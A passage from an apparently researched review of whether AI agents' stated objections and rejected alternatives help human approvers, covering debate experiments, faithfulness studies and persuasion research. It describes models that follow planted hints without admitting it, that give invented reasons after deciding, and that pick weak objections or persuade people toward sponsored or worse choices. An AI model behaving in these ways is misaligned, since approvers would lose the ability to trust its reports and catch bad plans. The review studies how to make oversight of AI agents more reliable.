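Two newer studies measured people's accuracy before and after they heard the arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, and could question the AIs over three rounds. Carro and colleagues used claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and each person judged only one. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

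| Study | Set-up | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, judges became more accurate after a debate but not after consultancy. The averages for consultancy hide large changes in both directions, because a single persuasive AI corrected some judges and misled others. The session counts that Rahman and colleagues report imply that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Judges who started with the correct answer gave it up about half the time when the consultant argued against it.

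Debate did more to protect people from being misled than to help them correct mistakes. Judges with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Sceptical judges became more accurate in both set-ups, and the advantage of debate was small enough to be due to chance.

The second study's judges started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so their apparently larger gain took them only modestly above it, to 57.6%. The debate group had about 90 judges and the consultancy group about 80, so the nine-point difference in their final accuracy could be due to chance. The evidence that debate improved judges' accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy.

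Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of small groups, weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing. For an important plan, a firm might therefore gain more by asking several approvers to decide separately than by having them meet.

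Debate was less useful to AI judges weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most of the other models showed no clear gain, and one small model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Organisations that use cheaper models to review agents' actions can't assume that an opposing argument will improve those reviews.

### Rhetoric that moves the judge

An opponent can expose a bad argument, but it can also use one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks could sway people who were judging debates. Two AIs argued over who was guilty in a detective story, one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four tactics:

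- repeating and building on information from the opening, to take advantage of anchoring
- adding length
- including logical fallacies
- using technical-sounding jargon

Each tactic was applied to the true accusation in some debates and to the false one in others, while the opposing side's speeches stayed the same. The 369 participants each read one debate without seeing the original story, and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

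The tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. A side that would otherwise have won half the judges would win about 59% of them by using a tactic. The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but there were too few judges to establish that any particular one worked.

The figure probably overstates the effect of an average attempt at manipulation. Liu and colleagues first tried each rewritten debate on six AI models and kept it only if it changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. However, an AI trained to win over human judges would also keep whatever worked. The experiment shows that having an opponent does not fully protect people from manipulation. It doesn't show that debate makes them easier to manipulate, because it didn't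 compare debate with a single manipulative adviser.

Only 30% of people correctly identified which side had used a tactic. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among everyone else. Noticing the tactic may have helped them resist it. But people who already disbelieved a side may also have been readier to call it biased, since the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict.

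Judges were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second. This gap could come from speaking order or from differences between the stories. There were only four stories, and the order of the accusations in each never changed. The two stories in which the true accusation came first may have been easier to solve.

Among the judges who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may already have been better at solving cases. It would still be worth testing whether prompting judges to look at the physical evidence helps. The equivalent for a plan would be to ask which document supports each claim.

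### Who should write the objections

These results favour having a second AI argue against the plan. An agent that argues only for its own plan is in the consultant's position, and people often sided with consultants that were wrong. In both studies of debate, the opponents were copies of the same model, so the critic may not need to come from another company. Giving it a different task may be enough to produce a serious opposing case.

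But a copy of the agent could miss the same things. In the debates about COVID-19, the AIs were given sources relevant to the claim, whereas an agent and its critic have to choose what to look up. If the critic received only the storage plan and the agent's notes, it would argue about recovery times and never mention the contract. It would need its own access to the firm's files, and it would have to be told to look beyond what the agent had read.

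None of these experiments compared a separate critic with an agent that criticises its own plan. The closest evidence comes from evaluative AI, where a single system supplies both sides. One experiment on it found a benefit and another did not, so an agent's own objections could still be useful. But the agent controls how strong they look, and the approver has nothing to compare them with.

A critic also needs limits. If developers reward it for getting plans refused, it may learn to rely on length and jargon, and it may talk approvers out of good plans. A firm could limit the length of both sides' arguments and require each factual claim to come with a document that the approver can open on the same screen. It could also let the critic report that it found no serious problem, so that an objection would be some evidence of one.

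### From factual questions to plans

The judges in these experiments mostly answered factual questions with known answers, such as whether a claim was true or who had committed a crime, and did not approve plans. Choosing whom to promote, as some groups did, is closer to approving a plan, but the researchers had no measure of whether those groups chose well.

A plan can be bad even if every statement in it is true. The new storage provider may really be cheaper, and the copies may really be ready by Sunday, but whether the savings justify slower recovery depends on what the firm needs. A debate cannot settle that question in the way it can settle a claim about face masks. In the debate experiments, one of the two answers was always correct, whereas two AIs arguing over whether to move the records or compress them might both be wrong if the best choice is to leave the records alone.

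Wrong answers were also far more common in these experiments than bad plans may be at work. If one plan in 20 were bad, an approver who judged 70% of good plans and 70% of bad plans correctly would reject about eight good plans for every bad one they stopped. People reached roughly that accuracy after the debates about COVID-19.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people the same agent's plans with and without stated objections. Several 2026 studies come close. The fuller approval screens in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* added facts about policies, history and consequences, not arguments against the action. *Waypoint* (2026) compared a new planning tool with coding agents' built-in plan mode across 32 sessions. Participants started 21 rounds of revision with each. That count measures how often people asked for changes,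 not whether they caught the flaws.

The closest study is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which compared several prompts designed to make people think about an AI's plan. People reviewed plans and drafts, some containing errors, that the AI had produced for writing tasks. The study measured how often they missed errors and how often they doubted sound work. Researchers could use much the same design to test objections, by giving some people objections written by the AI that made the plan, others objections written by a second AI, and the rest only the plan.

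## Whether stated alternatives and objections reflect how the AI decided

The statement of objections attached to the storage plan includes a claim about the new provider, that recovering records from it will take longer. The approver can check this by asking the provider. The statement also includes a claim about how the agent decided, that the agent considered compressing the records and deleting old logs but rejected both because neither would save enough. The approver can check how much each option would save, but can't as easily check whether the savings affected the agent's choice.

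### Faithfulness, truth and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an AI's stated reasons are those that produced its choice, whether or not they are true. Suppose an agent recommends moving to a new provider and says it rejected compression because compression would save too little. If the agent rejected compression because it misread a table and concluded that the saving would be 5% when it would be 35%, the stated reason is faithful but false. If compression really would save too little, but the agent chose the move because an email from the finance director mentioned the new provider by name, the stated reason is true but unfaithful.

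Plausibility is how convincing a reason seems to a reader. *State over Tokens* (2025) explains that a model's written reasoning can present a valid path to an answer without being the path its computation took. It warns that rational-looking text can raise people's trust without justifying it. An approver can judge a reason's plausibility by reading it and its truth by looking things up. Judging its faithfulness, or whether it reflects how the agent decided, usually requires running the agent again.

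### Three histories of a rejected alternative

The line "I rejected compression because it would not save enough" can have any of three histories:

- The agent weighed compression, and the small saving decided against it.
- The agent weighed compression, but something else decided against it, such as the director's email.
- The agent never weighed compression. It settled on the move straight away and wrote compression in when it reached the part of the proposal that asks for rejected alternatives.

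The approver sees the same words in each case.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents often don't weigh alternatives. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) examined agents that came across a solution to their task and did not use it. An AI judge sorted these cases by what the agent's reasoning contained just after the discovery. In the overwhelming majority, the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it briefly and carried on with its original plan. Agents rarely rejected the solution deliberately, whether because they were suspicious of it or because they preferred their own approach. Any reason an agent later gave for rejecting a solution it had ignored would probably be made up.

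Models give more reasons for rejecting an alternative when asked for them. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models a question and short profiles of several candidate answers. Asking about rejected candidates raised the share of cases in which the models named something missing from a rejected candidate's profile from 20.8% to 72.5%. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact, and this share was almost the same whether or not the models had been asked.

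People also invent reasons. Rastogi cites an experiment in which researchers handed people a photograph of a face they had not chosen and presented it as their choice. At most 26% noticed, and the rest justified a choice they had not made. A human planner's list of rejected alternatives therefore deserves some of the same suspicion, though a colleague can remember who argued for what.

### Rerunning the choice with the reason removed

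A tester can check a stated reason by making it false and rerunning the choice, as Lumbroso proposes for agents' records of their decisions. If the agent really rejected compression because the saving was small, it should choose compression much more often when its files show a large saving. This is the same logic as testing an approver's counterfactual sensitivity, except that the tester measures the agent's choice instead of the approver's answer.

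The tester also has to change something irrelevant, because any edit can disturb a model's choice. The size of the reason's effect is

effect of R = P(agent chooses B | R made false) − P(agent chooses B | irrelevant fact changed),

where B is the rejected option and R the stated reason. The following numbers are invented. A tester runs the storage task 100 times in each of three versions, for two different agents that both gave the small saving as their reason:

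| Change to the firm's files | First agent chooses compression | Second agent chooses compression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times | 3 times |
| Compression software has a new supplier's address | 5 times | 5 times |
| Compression saves 32% instead of 12% | 68 times | 8 times |

The effect is 63 percentage points for the first agent, so the saving mattered a great deal. For the second agent it is 3 points, which could easily be chance. The tester could then try other changes to the second agent's files. If deleting the new provider's name from the director's email made the agent choose compression 60 times in 100, the email would be a much better explanation than the saving.

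A reason can fail this test and still be genuine. Suppose the second agent rejected compression both because it saved too little and because it would make the records slow to search. If the tester removes only one reason, the other still applies, so the tester has to remove both together. A reason can also pass when the agent never weighed the option. An agent that ignored compression at 12% may notice it at 32%, because that figure now meets the firm's target. To find out what happened in the original run, the tester needs a record of the files the agent opened and what it calculated before writing the plan. Even that record is incomplete, since a model can weigh an option without opening a file.

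The tester should require a statement of objections in every run, because requiring one can change the AI's choice. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked models to choose between risky options. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most of the conversational models closer to the choices of an ideally rational decision maker, but asking for a full mathematical explanation often moved them away again.

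Testing only the stated reasons would miss the ones an agent leaves out. For example, in *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an old model, to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time and cited age, skills and character as its reasons. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still preferred the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations mentioned gender.

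Their measure of faithfulness therefore covers every factor in the question. For each one, they estimate how much changing it shifts the model's answers and how often the model's explanations cite it. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two, so it is high when explanations often cite the factors with large effects and seldom cite those with small effects.

Rastogi's experiment comes closest to testing rejected alternatives. Where a model had rejected a candidate because its profile lacked a fact, such as a date of death, he added a sentence supplying it and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length to the same profile. In the run with the clearest result, three models gave about 380 usable pairs of answers. In 25 pairs, the model switched to the rejected candidate only when given the missing fact, and in 7 pairs it switched only when given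 the irrelevant sentence. The odds ratio is 3.57, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 8.26.

The stated reason therefore seems to have had some influence on the choice, but in more than nine pairs out of ten the two sentences had the same effect. Three other models gave a split of 10 to 6, which could be chance. The added facts also fitted the profiles more naturally than the irrelevant sentences did, and the effect weakened when Rastogi compared only the pairs closest in fluency. His strongest finding was that, in a version with six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when he added it to the profile the model had named than to one it had not mentioned. A tester who changes a fact about compression should therefore make the irrelevant change to compression too, not to the provider's brochure.

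### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from experiments with planted hints. A researcher gives a model a multiple-choice question, then gives it the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The best-known experiments, by Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025, used six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main result, that the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In a related test, Chen and colleagues rewarded models during training for exploiting hints. The models exploited them more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

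Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download them. He used 498 questions and the same six types of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. A hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 of the cases he analysed, and the reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not reliably do better. It also depended on the hint:

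| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates are much higher than those of 2025, but the two studies are hard to compare. The rate for DeepSeek-R1, which is in both, rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and his AI judge may have had a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. A second way of classifying the same responses gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The ranking of the hints is more useful here than any single percentage. Models least often acknowledged sticking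 to what they had supposedly said before, and an agent asked for alternatives to a plan it has drafted is under much the same pressure.

An approver usually reads the proposal but not the longer reasoning that came before it. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared models' reasoning with their answers in 10,506 cases from the same experiment where the model had followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, words connected with the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model made by OpenAI, mentioned a hint, although its reasoning did in 93% of cases.

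These figures probably overstate how much the models concealed. Young searched for keywords, including common words such as "source" and "pattern", which are more likely to appear by chance in a long stretch of reasoning. The models also had to select exactly one answer, and nobody asked them to explain what had influenced it. Someone who asks a model for objections is asking for reasons, so the model might mention some of these influences. The experiment still shows that a factor can be prominent in a model's reasoning and absent from what the user reads.

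### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A model may keep deliberating in writing after it has settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activity, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and they had another model read the unfinished reasoning and judge whether it had reached an answer yet. If the first two methods reveal the final answer long before the third finds one in the text, the model had already settled on its answer while it still appeared to be deliberating.

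On MMLU, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often detect the answer almost from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged gradually, and the text revealed it at a similar rate. Boppana and colleagues measure the mismatch with a number that is close to zero when the answer becomes clear to the probe and to a reader at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227. The models backtracked or expressed sudden realisations almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large change, so these moments seem to be more than a habit of style.

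Whether this applies to a plan probably depends on how routine the task is for the model. An agent that has to work out an unusual migration may actually compare its options as it writes. But an agent that treats "cut the storage bill" as a familiar request may have settled on a cheaper provider by the first line, so what it later writes about compression as an alternative has no effect on the choice.

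Even where reasoning does affect the answer, readers are bad at telling which parts of it did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the importance of a step as the change it makes to the model's chance of reaching its final answer:

importance of a step = P(same answer | reasoning up to and including the step) − P(same answer | reasoning before the step).

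They estimated these probabilities by letting the model continue 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, two steps began with the thought that there might be an error. The first made no difference, but the second led the model to a wrong sign in one coordinate and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

In the small model that Du and colleagues studied most closely, only about 2% of steps changed the probability by a clear margin of more than ten points. AI judges that read the text were poor at finding those steps. The best one scored one-ninth of the maximum that noise in the estimates would allow. Judges trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the model's final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. A step that changes nothing may still contain a real calculation, because the model may have been sure to make that calculation whether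 or not it wrote it down. The study tested AI judges, not people, but an approver guessing which of five listed objections most influenced the agent has less information than those judges had.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) had models play poker, where a researcher can compare an agent's reasoning, stated decision and action. The agents' actions matched their stated decisions better than those decisions followed from their reasoning. An approver who confirms that an agent carried out its plan therefore learns little about why it proposed that plan. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so written reasoning may become less informative over time.

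### Explanations that help predict behaviour

The hint experiments look for failures, and a different test gives a more favourable result. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models cases such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

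gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the observers were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain would be 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases. A model's own explanations helped more than another model's explanations of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own criteria and are not just guessing what a reader would find sensible. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped human participants as well as AI judges, though how much they helped depended on how the researchers chose the second case.

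Between 5% and 15% of the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study were so misleading that all five observers predicted wrongly. In one moral dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. But it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

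These results do not contradict the hint experiments, because an explanation can improve predictions and still leave out something important. An approver who reads many proposals from the same agent may learn roughly which considerations influence its decisions, but that gives less assurance than knowing why it rejected compression in this case.

### Training models to give their real reasons

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the prediction test into a training method. With planted hints, it works as follows:

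1. The model answers a question with a hint and the same question without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the hinted version and predicts the answer to the other one.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state whether the hint influenced it, with up to ten attempts.
4. Training favours reasoning that led to correct predictions and discourages reasoning that did not.

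The method rewards a model only for being open about hints, not for ignoring them. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and added that they thought it wasn't. The trained model reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, then stated that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's view.

On a set of logic problems, the share of influenced answers that the simulator could detect rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The improvement carried over to types of hint that were not used in training. Prompting helped much less. Hase and Potts tried prompts that told one model to reason exhaustively, defined faithfulness and described the test, but training beat the best of these prompts by 25 points on a score that balances detection against false alarms. Telling an agent to give its real reasons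 is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Two other results are discouraging for statements of objections. When the researchers replaced hints with ordinary variations on a question, prediction accuracy improved by only about 2 points. Training also barely helped with evidence against an option, such as a note marking one answer as incorrect. The balanced score rose only from 53% to 57% for hints against an answer, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of one. "I rejected compression because of R" is a report about evidence against an option, so it belongs to the kind that training improved least.

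Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, trained models to stop reasoning once they had committed to an answer. They used a probe to detect responses with a lot of reasoning after that point, and gave those responses no reward. This cut such reasoning by 11% to 100% across tests of mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge, without loss of accuracy. Penalising length alone made the problem worse. The method would be hard to combine with a mandatory list of rejected alternatives, because an agent that has already decided can only fill in the list afterwards.

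A developer can also train a model to behave as it describes itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat a self-description as faithful if it is consistent with the model's behaviour, so training can change either one. An agent that gives the size of the saving as its reason, when the director's email swayed it, could learn to admit the email's influence or, as the firm would presumably prefer, to choose by the saving.

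### From quiz questions to plans

Most of these experiments used questions with a few fixed options and a hint that no real task would contain. Because the options came with the question, the model could not invent new ones. An agent drawing up a plan has to think of its own alternatives, so it can more easily add some after it has decided. In this respect, the experiments may overstate how well the alternatives in a plan reflect how the agent decided.

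Other differences give more reason to trust the reasons stated for a plan than those stated for a quiz answer. Models' written reasoning followed their real progress more closely on hard questions than on easy ones, and many plans are hard. An agent also leaves a record of the files it read and the calculations it ran, whereas a model answering a quiz leaves only text. Models under test often had no reason to mention a hint, but an agent told to state objections is asked directly what counted against its plan. However, none of these studies had an agent list its rejected alternatives and then reran the whole task with the stated reasons changed.

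The percentages also come from particular models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 are long out of date, and Rastogi and Du and colleagues used small open models. The general finding that a stated reason may not be the one that drove the decision has held up across many models, but the rate for a current agent planning a data migration could be anywhere between the lowest and highest percentages reported.

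### What an unfaithful statement is worth

An agent's objections can be useful to the approver even if they do not report how the agent decided. As with a devil's advocate, the approver can check an objection without knowing whether it was sincere. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a plausible rationale can suggest hypotheses or possible reasons, even though it does not show what produced a decision. An approver can treat an objection as a suggestion of where to look. If the objections fall short, it is more likely because the agent missed a serious flaw than because it was insincere about the flaws it listed.

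A reason for rejecting an alternative is different, because people use it to decide what to do next. Suppose the approver would prefer to keep the records where they are, and reads that the agent rejected compression because it saves too little. They might pay for better compression software and ask the agent to plan again. If the saving didn't affect the agent's choice, the agent will propose the move again with a new reason, and the firm will have wasted its money. The stated reason can also hide the strongest objection to the plan. An approver who knew that the agent had picked this provider because of a passing mention in an email would probably want another comparison of providers. Similarly, an employer would want to know that gender had decided the choice between two nurses.

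A list of rejected alternatives also implies that the agent searched for other options. An approver who reads that it considered compression and deletion assumes that it looked for ways to avoid moving the records, and sees less need to look for others. If the agent added both after deciding, nobody has looked for alternatives, and it may have picked these two because they were easy to dismiss. They are still real options, but listing them is no evidence that better ones don't exist.

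The agent's record can sometimes show whether it investigated an alternative. In the storage example, the agent looked through the firm's bills and compared providers. If the record shows nothing else, the agent probably never worked out what compression would save, and its explanation for rejecting compression describes a comparison it did not make.

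## When answering an objection makes a plan more persuasive

An objection can make a plan more persuasive if the plan also answers it. Suppose the agent adds a sentence to its storage proposal: "Recovering old records will take a day instead of an hour, but staff asked for only three of them last year." An approver who had worried about recovery times can stop worrying, and one who hadn't may be impressed that the agent thought of it. Both may be more willing to approve the plan than if the agent had mentioned no objection, even though the plan still breaches the contract.

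### Two-sided messages

Persuasion researchers call a message one-sided if it contains only arguments for its conclusion, and two-sided if it also mentions arguments against it. A two-sided message is refutational if the writer tries to answer the opposing arguments, and non-refutational if the writer only mentions them. The agent's message was non-refutational when it said only that recovery would take longer, but its new sentence is refutational.

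Messages that mention opposing arguments (two-sided messages) are on average more persuasive than one-sided ones if they refute those arguments, and less persuasive if they don't. Allen's 1991 review, *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*, found this pattern, as did O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives the effect sizes. Refuting the opposing arguments had an average advantage over ignoring them equivalent to a correlation of 0.08, across 42 studies. Mentioning them without refuting them had an average disadvantage of 0.05, across 65 studies.

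These effects are small. If half of all readers accept a proposal, and equal numbers see each version, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 54% accept it with the answered objection and 46% without it. A correlation of −0.05 means that about 47.5% accept it with the unanswered objection and 52.5% without it.

Two-sided messages are also unreliable in any single case. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled all 107 studies of them and calculated a prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall. It ran from −0.28 to 0.27, so a two-sided message could noticeably increase or reduce persuasion. They examined 30 message design choices, and when they took account of one further condition, 90 of the 93 prediction intervals still included both positive and negative values.

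Researchers often cite Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising for the related finding that two-sided advertisements tend to seem more credible. O'Keefe and Hoeken left it out of their review because it counted several results from the same messages or participants. Such advertisements usually praise the brand on the attributes that matter most and concede a fault on a less important one. A proposer that wanted approval would choose its objections in a similar way.

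These figures don't show whether people were right to be persuaded. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* treats the advantage of refutation as good news, because people who answer objections to their view, as fair arguers should, don't lose support by doing so. That is reasonable when the answers are sound. If staff really do need only three old records a year, the approver should worry less about recovery times. But if answering objections raises acceptance of good and bad plans alike, it makes approvers more willing to say yes without making them better at telling good plans from bad ones.

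The same paper reports that argument quality affects people more when they think more about a message, so a poor answer to an objection should do a plan little good with an attentive approver. With one who skims, it may work almost as well as a good answer. O'Keefe and Hoeken found an average correlation of 0.23 between giving more evidence and persuasiveness, and the amount of evidence was one of only two choices whose overall prediction interval excluded zero. An agent that supplies pages of figures on recovery times may therefore gain more from the figures than from having raised the objection.

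### Inoculation against later objections

Answering an objection may also change how people respond to the next one. The psychologist William McGuire compared this to vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for a stronger one. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, used beliefs that hardly anyone questioned at the time, such as that everyone should see a doctor once a year. His 168 students read messages of about 600 words. Some messages gave two arguments for the belief. Others raised two objections, such as that annual check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and refuted them in detail. A message of similar length then attacked the belief, using either the refuted objections or new ones.

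Students rated their agreement from 1 to 15. Without any messages, the average was 12.44. After an attack, it depended on what they had read first:

| Read before the attack | Attack used the refuted objections | Attack used new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | – | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Reading an objection and its refutation protected students' beliefs almost completely when the same objection came up again, but gave no protection against new ones. Students who had also read supporting arguments lost only about half as much belief to new objections as students who had read nothing. McGuire's explanation is that reading a refuted objection makes people realise their belief is open to attack, which gives them a reason to take in the supporting arguments.

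An AI proposal that answers objections contains both refutations and arguments for the plan. An approver who reads it on Monday may therefore resist an objection about the contract that a colleague from the legal department raises on Thursday, even if the agent never mentioned it. The delay could strengthen this resistance. In two earlier studies, with gaps of two days and a week, reading refuted objections protected people's beliefs against new attacks, perhaps because they had had time to think of their own supporting reasons.

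Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (*Sixty Years Later*, 2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students, whose belief was attacked two to seven days after the first text. Belief fell by 1.40 points among students who had read objections with refutations, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. Reading refuted objections therefore had an advantage of about 0.5 standard deviations over reading supporting arguments (f = 0.26) and about 0.4 over reading nothing (f = 0.21). An earlier meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found less than half the advantage over supporting arguments (f = 0.11) and about the same advantage over reading nothing (f = 0.21).

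The result was weaker for antibiotics than for the other topic. On antibiotics, students who had read refuted objections did not resist persuasion reliably better than those who had read nothing. Fransen and colleagues also excluded anyone whose belief was below 10 just after the first text, which may have removed some people whose belief the objections had already weakened.

This may not apply well to approvals. Nobody regards a storage plan as a truism, and McGuire expected different results for beliefs that people know to be controversial. A contract clause is also harder to dismiss than an argument about medical facilities. Many approvers decide soon after reading, before they hear further objections. In Fransen's experiment, belief just after the first text was slightly lower among students who had read refuted objections (12.91) than among those who had read only supporting arguments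 (13.38). Inoculation is therefore a bigger risk when approvers consult other people after reading a proposal than when they decide immediately.

### Choosing which objections to state

In McGuire's experiment, the researcher chose the objections. In a statement of objections, the proposer does, and it can choose those that help its plan. The storage agent could write:

> I considered leaving the records with our present provider, but this would save nothing. The main objection to the move is slower recovery, but staff asked for only three old records last year.

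Every fact in this statement could be true. The only alternative it gives is to do nothing, which cannot meet the firm's target, so the move looks like the only serious option. The approver doesn't learn that compressing the records and deleting old logs might together save enough. The objection is real but minor, and the answer to it makes further checking seem unnecessary.

The word "main" also implies that the agent found nothing worse. A diligent approver may call the new provider, confirm the recovery times and feel that they have tested the plan, when they have tested only the part the agent pointed to. Someone who hadn't seen the agent's list might have started with a more basic question, such as where the records would be kept.

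A calculation with invented numbers shows how selection misleads. Suppose 10% of plans are bad. An honest agent reports the worst objection it has found, and this is a minor one for 95% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, because it sometimes misses the serious flaw. When the approver reads a minor objection, the chance that the plan is bad is

P(bad | minor objection) = (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%.

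The honest statement lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 4.5%. If the agent instead always picks a minor objection, the approver reads the same kind of statement for every plan, so it provides no information and the risk is still 10%. An approver who thinks the agent is honest will wrongly put it at 4.5%.

### Instructed and learned selection

A proposer may deliberately choose weak objections because its operator has told it to win approval or because it has adopted that aim itself. It may also have learned the habit in training. A developer might, for example, reward an agent whenever a person approves its plan. If people refuse when the agent mentions a problem like the contract and approve when it mentions slow recovery, training will make it mention problems like slow recovery more often, even if nobody intended this and the agent has no explicit aim of hiding anything.

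Researchers have observed AI models steering people's choices when instructed to. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When the chatbot was told to persuade people, 61.2% did. Five leading models from different companies had similar effects. Few people noticed the promotion. Those who had talked to the persuading chatbot averaged 17.9% out of a possible 100% on a score for correctly identifying the promoted books.

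Books are partly a matter of taste, so choosing a sponsored one isn't necessarily a mistake. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered the better fund's share by almost 30. Paid human advisers had less influence.

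Warnings have had mixed results. The chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Salvi and colleagues warned some people about promotion and labelled the sponsored books, but 55.5% of them still chose one, which was not reliably fewer than among people who weren't warned. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a blunter notice, which told people throughout the conversation that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion", did reduce persuasion. Stating objections could instead make an agent more persuasive, because it makes the agent look like a critic of its own plan.

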